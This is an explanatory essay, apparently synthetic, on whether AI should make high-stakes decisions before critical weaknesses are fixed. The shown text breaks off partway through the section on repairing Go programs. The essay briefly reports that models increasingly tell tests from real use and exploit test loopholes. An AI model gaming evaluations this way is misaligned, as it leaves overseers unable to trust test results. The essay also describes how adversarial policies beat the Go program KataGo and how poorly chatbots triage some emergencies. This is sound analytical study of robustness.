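# Should AI systems make decisions that affect people's lives before their serious weaknesses are found and fixed?

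## What does the question mean, and who has asked it?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a machine makes, or in practice determines, without a human judging the case independently. Employers, hospitals, courts and welfare agencies use software this way, and computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about which decisions, if any, a machine should make. The argument matters most for high-stakes decisions, meaning those that can lead to someone losing their life, health, liberty, income or home.

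Suppose a woman claims help with her rent. Her employer pays her every four weeks, so she has thirteen paydays a year, and one month contains two. The welfare agency's software adds up the wages she received that month, gets a total above the limit and rejects her claim, although her earnings have not changed. When she calls, the clerk sees the same total and repeats it to her. This case is invented, but governments have issued wrongful benefit decisions through software on a very large scale.

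Delegation means giving another agent or a machine the power to act on one's behalf, and it comes in degrees. The agency could have arranged the work in at least four ways:

1. The machine advises. The software flags the wage total, and a caseworker who has read the file makes up her own mind.
2. A person approves. The software drafts the refusal, and nothing happens until a caseworker signs it.
3. A person can intervene. The refusal goes out automatically, and a supervisor may stop or reverse it.
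4. No person is involved. The software rejects the claim and closes the file, and the claimant can at most appeal afterwards.

Human oversight is an arrangement in which a person can review, change or stop what an automated system decides. Everything in the list except the last item has some human oversight on paper. But a caseworker who has three minutes for each file and has signed hundreds of correct refusals will probably sign an incorrect one too. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence indicates that it is wrong. Where this bias is strong, the software makes the decision even though a person signs it.

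The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, distinguished the power to make a decision from the ability to make it. Many people may have the ability to make presidential decisions, but only one has the power, which comes from an election. The agency gave the benefit software its power, but that is not evidence of the software's ability.

### Average accuracy and worst-case behaviour

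Suppose the agency handles 10,000 claims in a month, and in 100 of them two paydays have fallen together. The software gets the other 9,900 right and all 100 of these wrong. Its overall accuracy is the average over the two groups, counting each by its share of the claims:

0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 0% = 99%

A second program also makes 100 mistakes but scatters them at random, so it too is 99% accurate. The first program is certain to wrongly refuse a claimant with two paydays, while the second has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. If she asks the agency to run her claim again, the first will refuse her every time, but the second will very likely get it right, assuming its mistakes are independent of one another.

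The fault in the first program is a critical weakness, meaning a kind of situation in which a system fails badly and repeatedly, and which its average score does not reveal. Ordinary testing can miss it. If the agency checks a random sample of 200 claims, there is about a 13% chance that the sample contains no claim with two paydays. On average it will contain two, and a good program with a few random errors would also get two in 200 wrong. To see the pattern, a tester has to sort the errors by pay cycle, and she will only do that if she already suspects that pay cycles matter. Moor made a version of this point about the programs of the 1970s when he said that a program that generally performs well may have hidden "bugs".

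Robustness is how well a system keeps working when inputs or conditions differ from those it was trained and tested on. Suppose a large local employer moves its staff to four-weekly pay, and claims with two paydays rise from 1% of the total to 10%. Accuracy drops to 90%, although the code hasn't changed. This is distribution shift, where the cases a system meets in use differ from those it learned from. People can also cause failures on purpose. If the software has the opposite weakness, and always accepts claims that report income in a certain way, a fraudster who discovers this can supply an adversarial input, one chosen to make the system fail. The past frequency of such claims is then a poor guide to how often they will occur, because fraudsters can submit them as often as they like.

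AI systems have improved, but their abilities are still uneven in this way. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the performance of leading general-purpose systems as "jagged" because they answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggle to count the objects in an image or recover from basic errors in a long task.

### The case for waiting, in three strengths

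People who argue for waiting say that an AI system should not make high-stakes decisions until someone has found and fixed its critical weaknesses, but they may mean quite different things by this.

The strictest version permits no use until every weakness is gone. The benefit software would have to stay off if even one group like the two-payday claimants remained undiscovered. Nobody can show that a complex system meets this standard, so for most useful systems it amounts to a permanent ban. Tests find the weaknesses that testers thought to look for, and a system that passes may still have others that nobody imagined. Even a proof that the program follows its specification would not help the woman in the example, because the specification may require the program to add up the month's wages.

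A more moderate version permits use once the system has passed a set level of testing and its developers have fixed the weaknesses they know about. An agency can put this into practice, but people can still dispute who sets the level and how much they can infer from a pass about weaknesses still unknown. The second problem seems to be getting worse for general-purpose AI. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

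The mildest version permits use only where failures are limited and reversible. It caps the damage that weaknesses can do, without requiring anyone to find them first. The agency might let the software approve claims but send every refusal to a caseworker. Whether a failure is reversible depends a good deal on timing. If someone spots a mistake within days, the agency can repay a month's missing rent before the tenant is evicted, which it could not undo.

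Governments face a related choice about when to regulate AI, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. This dilemma concerns the timing of regulation, not deployment, so a person can consistently want developers to wait and governments to act quickly.

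The main objection to all of this, the human-fallibility reply, is that people make mistakes too, so the fair comparison for a machine is the person it would replace, not perfection. In the law review article *Robophobia*, Woods says the crucial question is whether an algorithm outperforms current methods, not whether it has any flaws.

Another question is who answers for the harm when an agency hands a decision to an AI system. The worry is that this creates a responsibility gap, where someone ought to answer for a harm but nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. Someone may still be liable, meaning they have a legal duty to pay for the harm, because liability does not always require moral fault.

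### Weizenbaum's refusal

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the subject through ELIZA, a program he wrote in the mid-1960s. It scanned a typed sentence for keywords and rephrased the sentence, mostly as a question, like a psychotherapist who lets the client do the talking. The technique was simple and he explained it in print, but people confided in the program anyway. *The Limits of Computation*, a scholarly article on ELIZA, quotes his account of how startled he was by how quickly and deeply they became involved with it.

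Weizenbaum made his first general statement a few years later, in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972). He complained that people had let technology frame the questions, so that they asked "what electronic wizardry will make them safe?" instead of "Do we need these things?" He wrote that DENDRAL, which identified chemical structures, and Mathlab, which did applied mathematics, rested on explicit theories, so a user who thought a result was wrong could dispute the theory. But many of the programs that managers, governments and armies relied on were patchworks that teams of programmers had strung together until they worked, with no underlying theory to dispute. He concluded that "no human is any longer responsible" for the machine's output (quoted in *The Limits of Computation*), which is roughly the position of the clerk on the telephone.

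In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these might even be correct. He argued that computers still ought not to be given such tasks, because they would always reach their results "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

John McCarthy, who led artificial intelligence research at Stanford, read this as a prediction that machines will never be clever enough. Weizenbaum (1976) denied it in *A Response to John McCarthy*, saying he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He argued instead that a computer's experience of the world necessarily differs from a human upbringing, so its intelligence must stay alien to some human affairs. McCarthy could see no objection to a machine psychotherapist that cured people. Weizenbaum answered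 that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what patients lost in exchange. He feared that a machine's patients would learn to regard themselves as objects. He conceded that surgeons also have to distance themselves from their patients, but said a surgeon can still keep some sense of the patient as a whole person.

Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, summarized the book's argument in three steps: it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons; computers can never fully understand human problems, because parts of human experience cannot be described in any language; therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that call for understanding and empathy. Buchanan, who had worked on DENDRAL, found the first premise hard to apply because people sometimes want to be anonymous entities, as when they vote.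 He also warned that the position, taken to extremes, ranks the worst human decision-maker above the best possible program. He thought Weizenbaum's advice to renounce projects with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects" would rule out nearly any interesting research on energy, communication or transport.

The last criticism is valid, at least against the "not entirely foreseeable" half of the advice. Irreversibility is a more workable test, and the mildest case for waiting relies on it. The main argument is strongest where understanding the person is part of the task, as in therapy and perhaps in sentencing, and much weaker where the task is counting paydays.

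### Moor's demand for evidence

Three years after the book, Moor argued that most of the dispute should be investigated empirically. People could gather evidence on how well a computer does a given intellectual task, he argued, and for most tasks nobody yet knew whether computers would one day match human beings.

Moor had two main kinds of evidence in mind: the record of decisions and the justifications offered for them. Under clear standards the record is enough. If a bettor routinely picks the winning horse, it hardly matters that he cannot explain how. Under fuzzy standards, as when a professor grades papers, nobody can cleanly count right and wrong decisions, so the justifications matter more. Moor's example was MYCIN, a program that used over 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections and could explain how it had reached its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found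 its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. This figure measures competence, as Moor wanted, but it is an average, and he did not ask whether the other 25% of cases were concentrated in one kind of patient.

Moor was equally impatient with people who trust computers too readily. In one of his examples, a company announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only listed the 20% of staff with the least seniority. He held that "the computer says so" should carry no weight until someone has rigorously tested the computer's competence. He wanted people to ask exactly what that competence is and how anyone has demonstrated it.

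Moor argued against Weizenbaum that an outsider can judge well. A physician from elsewhere may treat the members of a tribe better than any of them could, and a computer that never catches an infection may still be very good at making decisions about infections. He added that Weizenbaum had left "bases" vague. The word could mean a program's internal workings or the reasons it can give, and Weizenbaum had not shown that either must always be unacceptable. Moor's argument seems right about competence, but it does less to answer the worry about psychotherapy, which is about what patients come to think of themselves, however good the treatment. Part of that worry is a prediction, though, and Moor's method can take it into account because he wanted people to investigate the consequences of computer decisions as well as their quality.

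Moor then rejected three general bans on computer decision-making. The first would keep computers from making decisions that humans want to make. Moor objected that a medical program might save many more lives than the doctors who want to keep the job. The second would keep them from making decisions that humans make more competently. He replied that some work, such as prolonged space travel, is so dull or dangerous that sparing people may be worth a loss of competence. The third would keep them from making decisions that humans cannot override. Here he imagined computer-driven cars that greatly reduced deaths, with the accident rate soaring whenever people took over. He thought there would then be a persuasive moral argument for not letting people override the computers. This was a thought experiment in 1979, and its force depends entirely on the accident figures he stipulated.

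He kept only one prohibition, that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. He also held that responsibility stays with people, since "one cannot sue a computer", but he expected economic pressure to discourage them from exercising it.

Johnson (2025) disputed that prohibition in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*. Johnson argues that computers cannot be kept from choosing values, because of how values are intertwined in computer decision making. In the benefit software, for example, a strict income check wrongly refuses more eligible people, and a loose one pays more ineligible people. Any setting gives one of those errors priority over the other, even if the person who entered it thought of it as a technical detail.

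### Which objections could better engineering answer?

If every weakness in the benefit software were repaired, it would be right for every group of claimants in every month, and it would print its reasons in plain language. That would remove the complaint about two paydays and any complaint about hidden bugs or fragile performance. Opacity is also a repairable weakness, at least in part. Buchanan thought a program became less dangerous, in anyone's hands, if it could show its line of reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions.

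Other objections remain after the system is fixed. Someone still chose the income limit and the balance between wrongful refusals and wrongful payments. Someone also still has to answer to the claimant. An agency can arrange that by naming an official with the authority to reverse a refusal, but this means changing the institution rather than the code. Weizenbaum's objection to the machine judge also remains, because it did not depend on the error rate.

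Waiting until an AI system's serious weaknesses are fixed makes sense only if they can, in principle, be fixed. Weizenbaum thought computers should not act as judges or therapists however much they improved, so people who share his view have no reason to wait for a better machine. For everyone else, much depends on how such weaknesses arise in systems that otherwise perform very well.

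## Why can a system that beats experts still fail badly?

The case for waiting rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system that performs very well on average can still have critical weaknesses.
2. If it makes high-stakes decisions, people will run into those weaknesses by accident or exploit them on purpose.
3. The people harmed did not choose the risk.
4. Therefore someone should find and fix the weaknesses before the system makes such decisions.

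The first two premises are empirical. One clear example is enough to show that high average performance and critical weaknesses can go together. It is harder to show that people will run into the weaknesses, because that depends on how rare the triggering situation is, how many decisions the system makes and whether anyone gains from a failure. If a weakness affects one case in 10,000, it will cause about 1,000 bad decisions a year in a system that handles ten million cases annually, but none in most years in a system that handles a few hundred.

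Whether people chose the risk depends partly on the facts of what they knew and whether they could refuse. The woman claiming help with her rent has no other agency to apply to. Someone who types symptoms into a chatbot has chosen to use it, though probably without knowing where it fails. The conclusion also depends on a moral premise, roughly that nobody should impose a serious and avoidable risk on people who have not accepted it. It also rests on the assumptions that testers can find the weaknesses and that waiting does less harm than it prevents.

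### The Go program that loses to a weak player

The clearest evidence that a system that beats experts can still have critical weaknesses comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

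In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to attack KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It had learned by playing against itself, so throughout training it had faced an opponent that was trying to win.

KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and it searches possible continuations before each move. The more positions it searches, the better it plays. Without search, it is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is much stronger than any human when it searches 4,096 positions per move.

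The attacking program trained against a frozen copy of KataGo that no longer learned. It started from random settings and learned only from its own side of each game, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required the ability to run KataGo on any position, but not access to its internal settings. An attacker that loses every game learns slowly, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, they moved it to a stronger version or gave KataGo more search.

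The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on. The researchers patched this by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the patched version, and it exploited a different weakness. It won every test game in which KataGo played without search, with or without the patch. When the unpatched version searched 4,096 positions per move, the new attacker still won 97.3% of 1,000 games. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

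In these games the attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then closes in on it. An undefended ring is as easy to capture as any other undefended group, and a competent human would see the danger and respond, but KataGo plays on as if the ring were safe. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often corrects this only one move before the attacker captures the whole ring, when the game is already lost.

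More search lowered the attacker's win rate, but slowly. When the researchers let KataGo examine ten million positions per move, about 2,400 times as many as before, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. At that setting, a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer.

The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but human amateurs easily beat the attacker. The attacker's wins must therefore come from a specific fault in KataGo rather than from greater skill at Go.

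A Go expert on the research team then studied the attacker's games and learned the method well enough to use it without a computer's help. Playing online, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection with the team. The expert even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the same method against four more strong programs, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. The attacking program did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, because it was still predicting KataGo's replies and could not adapt the method as a person who understood it could.

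KataGo's developers tried to train the weakness away, but the attacker recovered much of its success after further training.

### What a board game can show

The experiment establishes the first premise about as firmly as an experiment can. It also shows that long and successful use is weak evidence of safety. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo to practise and analyse games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before they did.

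That history is a problem for the second premise. If thousands of people used KataGo for years without noticing the weakness, ordinary users did not run into it often enough to matter. It became important when someone searched for it using a lot of computing power, after which a good player could copy the method from game records. The Go results are therefore strong evidence about deliberate exploitation but provide little evidence about accidents.

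Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Their attacker could play as many practice games as it needed, but a fraudster facing a welfare agency's private software may get only a few attempts before somebody notices. Go also has an undisputed winner, so nobody can argue about whether KataGo failed. Decisions about people often have no such clear result, which complicates the medical evidence a good deal.

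### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model raises an alert and a clinician decides what to do, so its role is formally advisory. But when the model misses a patient, the clinician gets no alert to review.

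In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues published an external validation of a sepsis prediction model, meaning a test by outsiders on patients the developer had not used. Other teams ran similar tests at other health systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that in these tests the model was bad at telling apart patients who would and would not develop sepsis, and that its scores did not match patients' real risk.

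The usual measure of the first ability is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who goes on to develop sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside validations of Epic's first model found AUCs ranging from 0.47, which is slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which is useful.

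Epic released a replacement in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, of which 7,401 involved sepsis. The new model did better than the old one everywhere:

| | First model | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest to highest health system | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

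The second row is calculated as if each hospital system had set the alarm to catch 60% of sepsis cases. This required a threshold score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

The AUC also leaves out some patients. In the first hour after arrival, the replacement cannot give a reliable score without a blood count. On Epic's advice, the researchers therefore excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. At Michigan this removed 30.1% of sepsis cases. An alarm set to catch 60% of the remaining cases would catch about 42% of all sepsis cases (0.60 × 0.699). A hospital manager who saw only the AUC would not know that these patients had been excluded.

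The first sepsis model never beat experts, so its failure is of a different kind from KataGo's. It is still relevant to whether people will meet weaknesses by accident, because its problems reached hospitals in normal use, without anyone attacking it. Many hospitals install such tools without checking them on their own patients. According to Epic, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original model in August 2025, almost three years after its replacement came out. The studies measured predictions, not deaths, so they don't show how many patients the model harmed.

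### Changing the words but not the illness

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, do very well on medical exams. But patients' messages do not read like exam questions. Researchers have tested whether this matters by changing messages in ways that should make no medical difference.

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages and compared the advice that four models, including GPT-4, gave before and after. They used 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit. Some of the nine changes altered or removed the patient's gender, some made the tone uncertain or dramatic, and others added typing errors, extra spaces, exclamation marks or unusual capitals. The researchers checked whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to get a test or other resource.

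Language models often give different answers to the same message, so Gourabathina and colleagues counted only the changes beyond this variation. Rewording the message changed the advice on whether patients should manage at home an extra 7 times in 100 on average. Dramatic language had the largest effect, at about 13 in 100. The changes also tended to reduce care. After rewording, the models told patients to stay at home wrongly, judged by clinicians' own answers, about 4 percentage points more often.

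Overall accuracy on these written cases hardly changed, so the average hid the extra mistakes in one direction, much as it hid the refusals in the two-payday example. After the researchers added blank spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for women than for men. In a separate test of disease diagnosis on 1,333 cases, rewording lowered the models' accuracy by about 7 percentage points, including when they questioned a simulated patient.

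These results have some weaknesses. A small language model both wrote the reworded messages about tone and gender and classified the answers, although the researchers checked samples by hand. A doctor might also learn something useful about how a patient feels from a dramatic tone, but not from extra spaces. The models tested are also several generations old.

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote 6,614 pairs of questions about treatments, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?", and gave the models the same summaries of clinical trials for both questions in a pair. Because the evidence is the same, the models should reach the same conclusion either way.

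The two answers agreed 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when a model answered the same positive question twice. The wording effect is therefore real but small, about 4 percentage points, and most of the disagreement is random variation. The effect grew when a simulated patient kept pressing the same view over several messages. Another language model judged whether answers agreed, which may account for some of the noise.

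As with the two benefit programs, asking again may expose a random error, but it won't help someone whose usual way of writing pushes the model toward the wrong advice each time.

### Chatbots and emergencies

Language models can do well on average at triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* reports that ChatGPT 4o chose the same urgency level as physicians in 76.1% of paediatric emergency cases, compared with 53.1% for nurses. Safety depends largely on which cases the model rates differently from physicians.

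OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the public, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the service on 60 cases written by clinicians. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. In each of its 960 responses, the chatbot had to choose one of four triage levels, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. The researchers compared its choice with the level that three physicians had assigned.

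In cases with only one correct level of urgency, the system was most accurate in the middle of the range. It was right in 93.0% of cases where the patient needed to see a doctor within weeks, but in only 48.4% of emergencies (31 of 64 responses). In the other 33 emergency responses, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

All 64 responses came from four written cases covering two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In an extra test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot missed none of 128. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognizes textbook emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is likely to progress. In the asthma case, the chatbot mentioned a warning sign in the patient's blood and then explained it away.

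Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that the test was too much like an exam. It made the chatbot answer with a single letter, forbade it to ask questions and told it to use only the information in the message. They gave the same four emergency cases to six other leading models and varied the format:

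| Patient's message | Model's answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One letter, original exam format | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write | One letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write | Free text | 50% |

Every free-text answer that counted as a miss still told the patient to get care the same day. A typical one told the diabetic patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not take them. The scorers put that answer in the 24-to-48-hour category because its emergency advice was conditional. A physician who reviewed two of these answers called both safe, and did not agree that the asthma patient needed the emergency department immediately.

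So we can't take 52% as the share of real emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, and they concede that their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. The asthma case without test results caused trouble in every format. It is still unclear whether that is a critical weakness or a disagreement among doctors, a kind of dispute that doesn't arise in Go.

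Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, which can display a helpline when a user may be at risk of suicide. For one patient who described suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 versions. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the risk, it appeared in none. Only four of 14 such cases triggered the banner at all. This finding is harder to explain away as a disagreement about the right triage level, because an irrelevant detail determined whether the same patient saw the helpline.

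The advice also changed when friends or family played down symptoms, but only in borderline cases where doctors could reasonably choose either of two levels. In those cases, the recommendation shifted 13.3% of the time with such comments and 3.3% without them. Nearly all the shifted answers stayed within the range physicians considered acceptable, so the shifts are more a sign of fragility than a source of dangerous errors.

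More recent models still underestimate urgency more often in high-risk cases, where the mistake matters most. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* scored 150 responses from each of three chatbots on respiratory problems. ChatGPT-5.5 rated 4.7% of all cases and 8% of high-risk cases as less urgent than they were. The figures were 9.3% and 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 13.3% and 22% for Grok 4.1. Each model had only 50 responses to high-risk cases, so ChatGPT-5.5's 8% is four answers.

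A model's stated confidence isn't a reliable warning either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots on psychiatric cases and asked them to rate their confidence. The chatbots rated 23 emergencies as less urgent than they were and reported high confidence every time, as they did for almost all their other answers. KataGo similarly estimated a 99% chance of winning shortly before it lost its ring. A supervisor who reviewed only the cases that a system marked as uncertain would have missed all of these errors.

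### Where the weaknesses come from

Developers usually train a system to make as few mistakes as possible on average over its training examples, so getting rare situations right counts for very little. Suppose a system always fails in a situation that makes up one in a million training examples. Fixing that failure completely would lower its average error rate by 0.0001 percentage points, almost exactly as much as lowering its error rate on ordinary cases from 1% to 0.9999%. If the situation never occurs in training, fixing the failure would not lower the average at all.

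Some weaknesses come from shortcuts, which are features that go along with the right answer in the training data but won't reliably do so in use. Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. This works well in old hospital records, because doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection. It helps much less on the ward, because by the time antibiotics are ordered, the doctor already suspects the infection that the alarm is supposed to reveal. Wong and colleagues name this as a possible cause of the model's poor results. Epic's replacement model kept most of its accuracy on predictions made before clinicians had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis.

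The rewording experiments may involve shortcuts too. Gourabathina and colleagues removed every mention of gender from some messages and had the models predict the patient's gender. The advice still differed between patients predicted to be men and those predicted to be women. This suggests that writing style affects the advice, but it doesn't show what in the training data caused this.

Even a system that has learned nothing misleading can fail when it is used on cases unlike those it was trained on, a problem called distribution shift. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI tools for sepsis, gives differences in hospitals' patients, routines and record quality as reasons why models that are accurate in research do worse elsewhere. Epic's replacement model was weakest at the two sites that consisted only of a specialist referral centre, where patients were sicker and more often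 developed sepsis after admission. The shift is larger for language models. Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test them on medical exam questions, while people use them for tasks "pretty far from that", such as judging how severe a case is.

Adversarial inputs exploit a system's remaining faults, even those that ordinary users would rarely encounter. This is why KataGo, a Go program that was superhuman against opponents trying to play well, could lose almost every game to an opponent that exploited its faults instead.

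Wang and colleagues point out that a program playing against itself tends to find the easy exploits and learn to resist them. The weaknesses that remain are in situations its own style of play rarely reaches. As a system improves, its remaining weaknesses may therefore become rarer and harder to find in normal use, but stay just as severe for the people they affect.

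## Can such weaknesses be found and fixed before use?

The simplest way to test a system is to run it many times and count the failures. If a tester finds none, she can conclude that the failure rate is probably low, but not that it is zero. She can work out how low with a short calculation.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of cases, and the tester draws n cases at random from those it will meet in use. The chance that it gets one case right is 1 − p, so the chance that it gets all n right is (1 − p)ⁿ. She wants to rule out every value of p that would make a clean record unlikely. By convention, "unlikely" means a chance of 5% or less, so the borderline value of p satisfies

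(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 3/n or worse would pass the test at most one time in twenty, not that there is a 95% chance that the system is safe.

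For the benefit software, 200 correct decisions in a row rule out only error rates above 1.5%. The two-payday fault affects 1% of claims, so this test could easily miss it. The tester would need 299 correct decisions in a row to rule out a fault that common, and about 30,000 to rule out one that affects one claim in 10,000.

She can do much better if she knows where to look, because nearly all the claims in a random test are easy cases. If she tests only claims with two paydays, she will see the fault on the first one. If she tests 300 of them and the software gets them all right, she can put its error rate for that group below 1%.

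### Counting miles

Road deaths are rare per mile, so driverless cars would have to drive a very long way to show that they are as safe as human drivers. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, calculated how far. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

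This is the least demanding target. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and success would show only that the cars are no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it takes to measure the cars' failure rate, or to show that they are better than human drivers:

| Miles needed to | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
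|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate like the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

All these figures use 95% confidence. In the last row, the testers also have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

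Testers can therefore learn a good deal about crashes and injuries from road testing, but very little about deaths until a fleet is enormous. The closer the cars' death rate is to that of human drivers, the more miles testers need to show a difference. If the cars had 5% fewer deaths, it would take 215 billion miles. The human rate also changes, and fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

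Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has driven far more miles than the test fleets of 2016. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, reports that Waymo's software passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. At that pace, the total would be about 235 million by early November 2026, but it may already have passed 275 million if the pace has increased. That is plenty for comparing injuries with those of human drivers, but only just enough for the easiest test on deaths.

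Even this overstates the evidence, because Waymo keeps changing the software. Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, had already argued in 1993 that nobody can demonstrate very low failure rates in software by testing it. Suppose an aircraft's control program must fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years with a thousand copies running at once. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quoted Strigini defending RAND's conclusion. Strigini also pointed out that the calculation assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes during the test.

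Waymo issued one driverless release of its software on August 20, 2025 and another on November 5. At two million miles a week, the August version could have driven at most about 22 million miles before the next release. Even if nobody had died in that time, the rule of three would exclude only death rates above about 14 per 100 million miles, more than twelve times the human rate. Miles driven by older versions provide some evidence about a new version's safety, since much of the program presumably carries over. But nobody can calculate how much evidence they provide, and the August release turned out to contain a new fault.

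### When someone is looking for the failure

The rule of three also assumes that cases in use arrive in the same way as cases in the test. An opponent deliberately breaks this assumption. Suppose the benefit software wrongly pays one kind of claim that makes up one in a million claims. A tester who checks a million random claims has a 37% chance of seeing none of that kind, but a fraudster who learns about the fault can submit that kind every time.

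So a failure rate depends on both the system and whoever or whatever supplies its inputs. Years of ordinary play did not reveal how badly KataGo would do against a trained attacker.

Developers can attack their own systems before anyone else does. This works better than random trials, but it is more useful for proving a system unsafe than safe, because if every attack fails, the developers learn only that those attackers found nothing with the time and computing power they had.

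### Three attempts to repair a Go program

After a weakness is found, developers still have to remove it. Go is a good test of whether they can, because the original fault is well understood, a novice can quickly learn to defend against it, and an attacker can only make legal moves. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They wanted a program that would not make losing mistakes a human would avoid, and that nobody could beat with little computing power. To judge each defence, they trained new attackers against the repaired program, because a real opponent would also adapt.

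KataGo's developers had been using one of these defences since December 2022. They started a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08%, from hand-made positions containing the dangerous ring of stones. The program learned to beat the original attacker every time. But Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, and it again won most of its games with a slight variation on the same trick.

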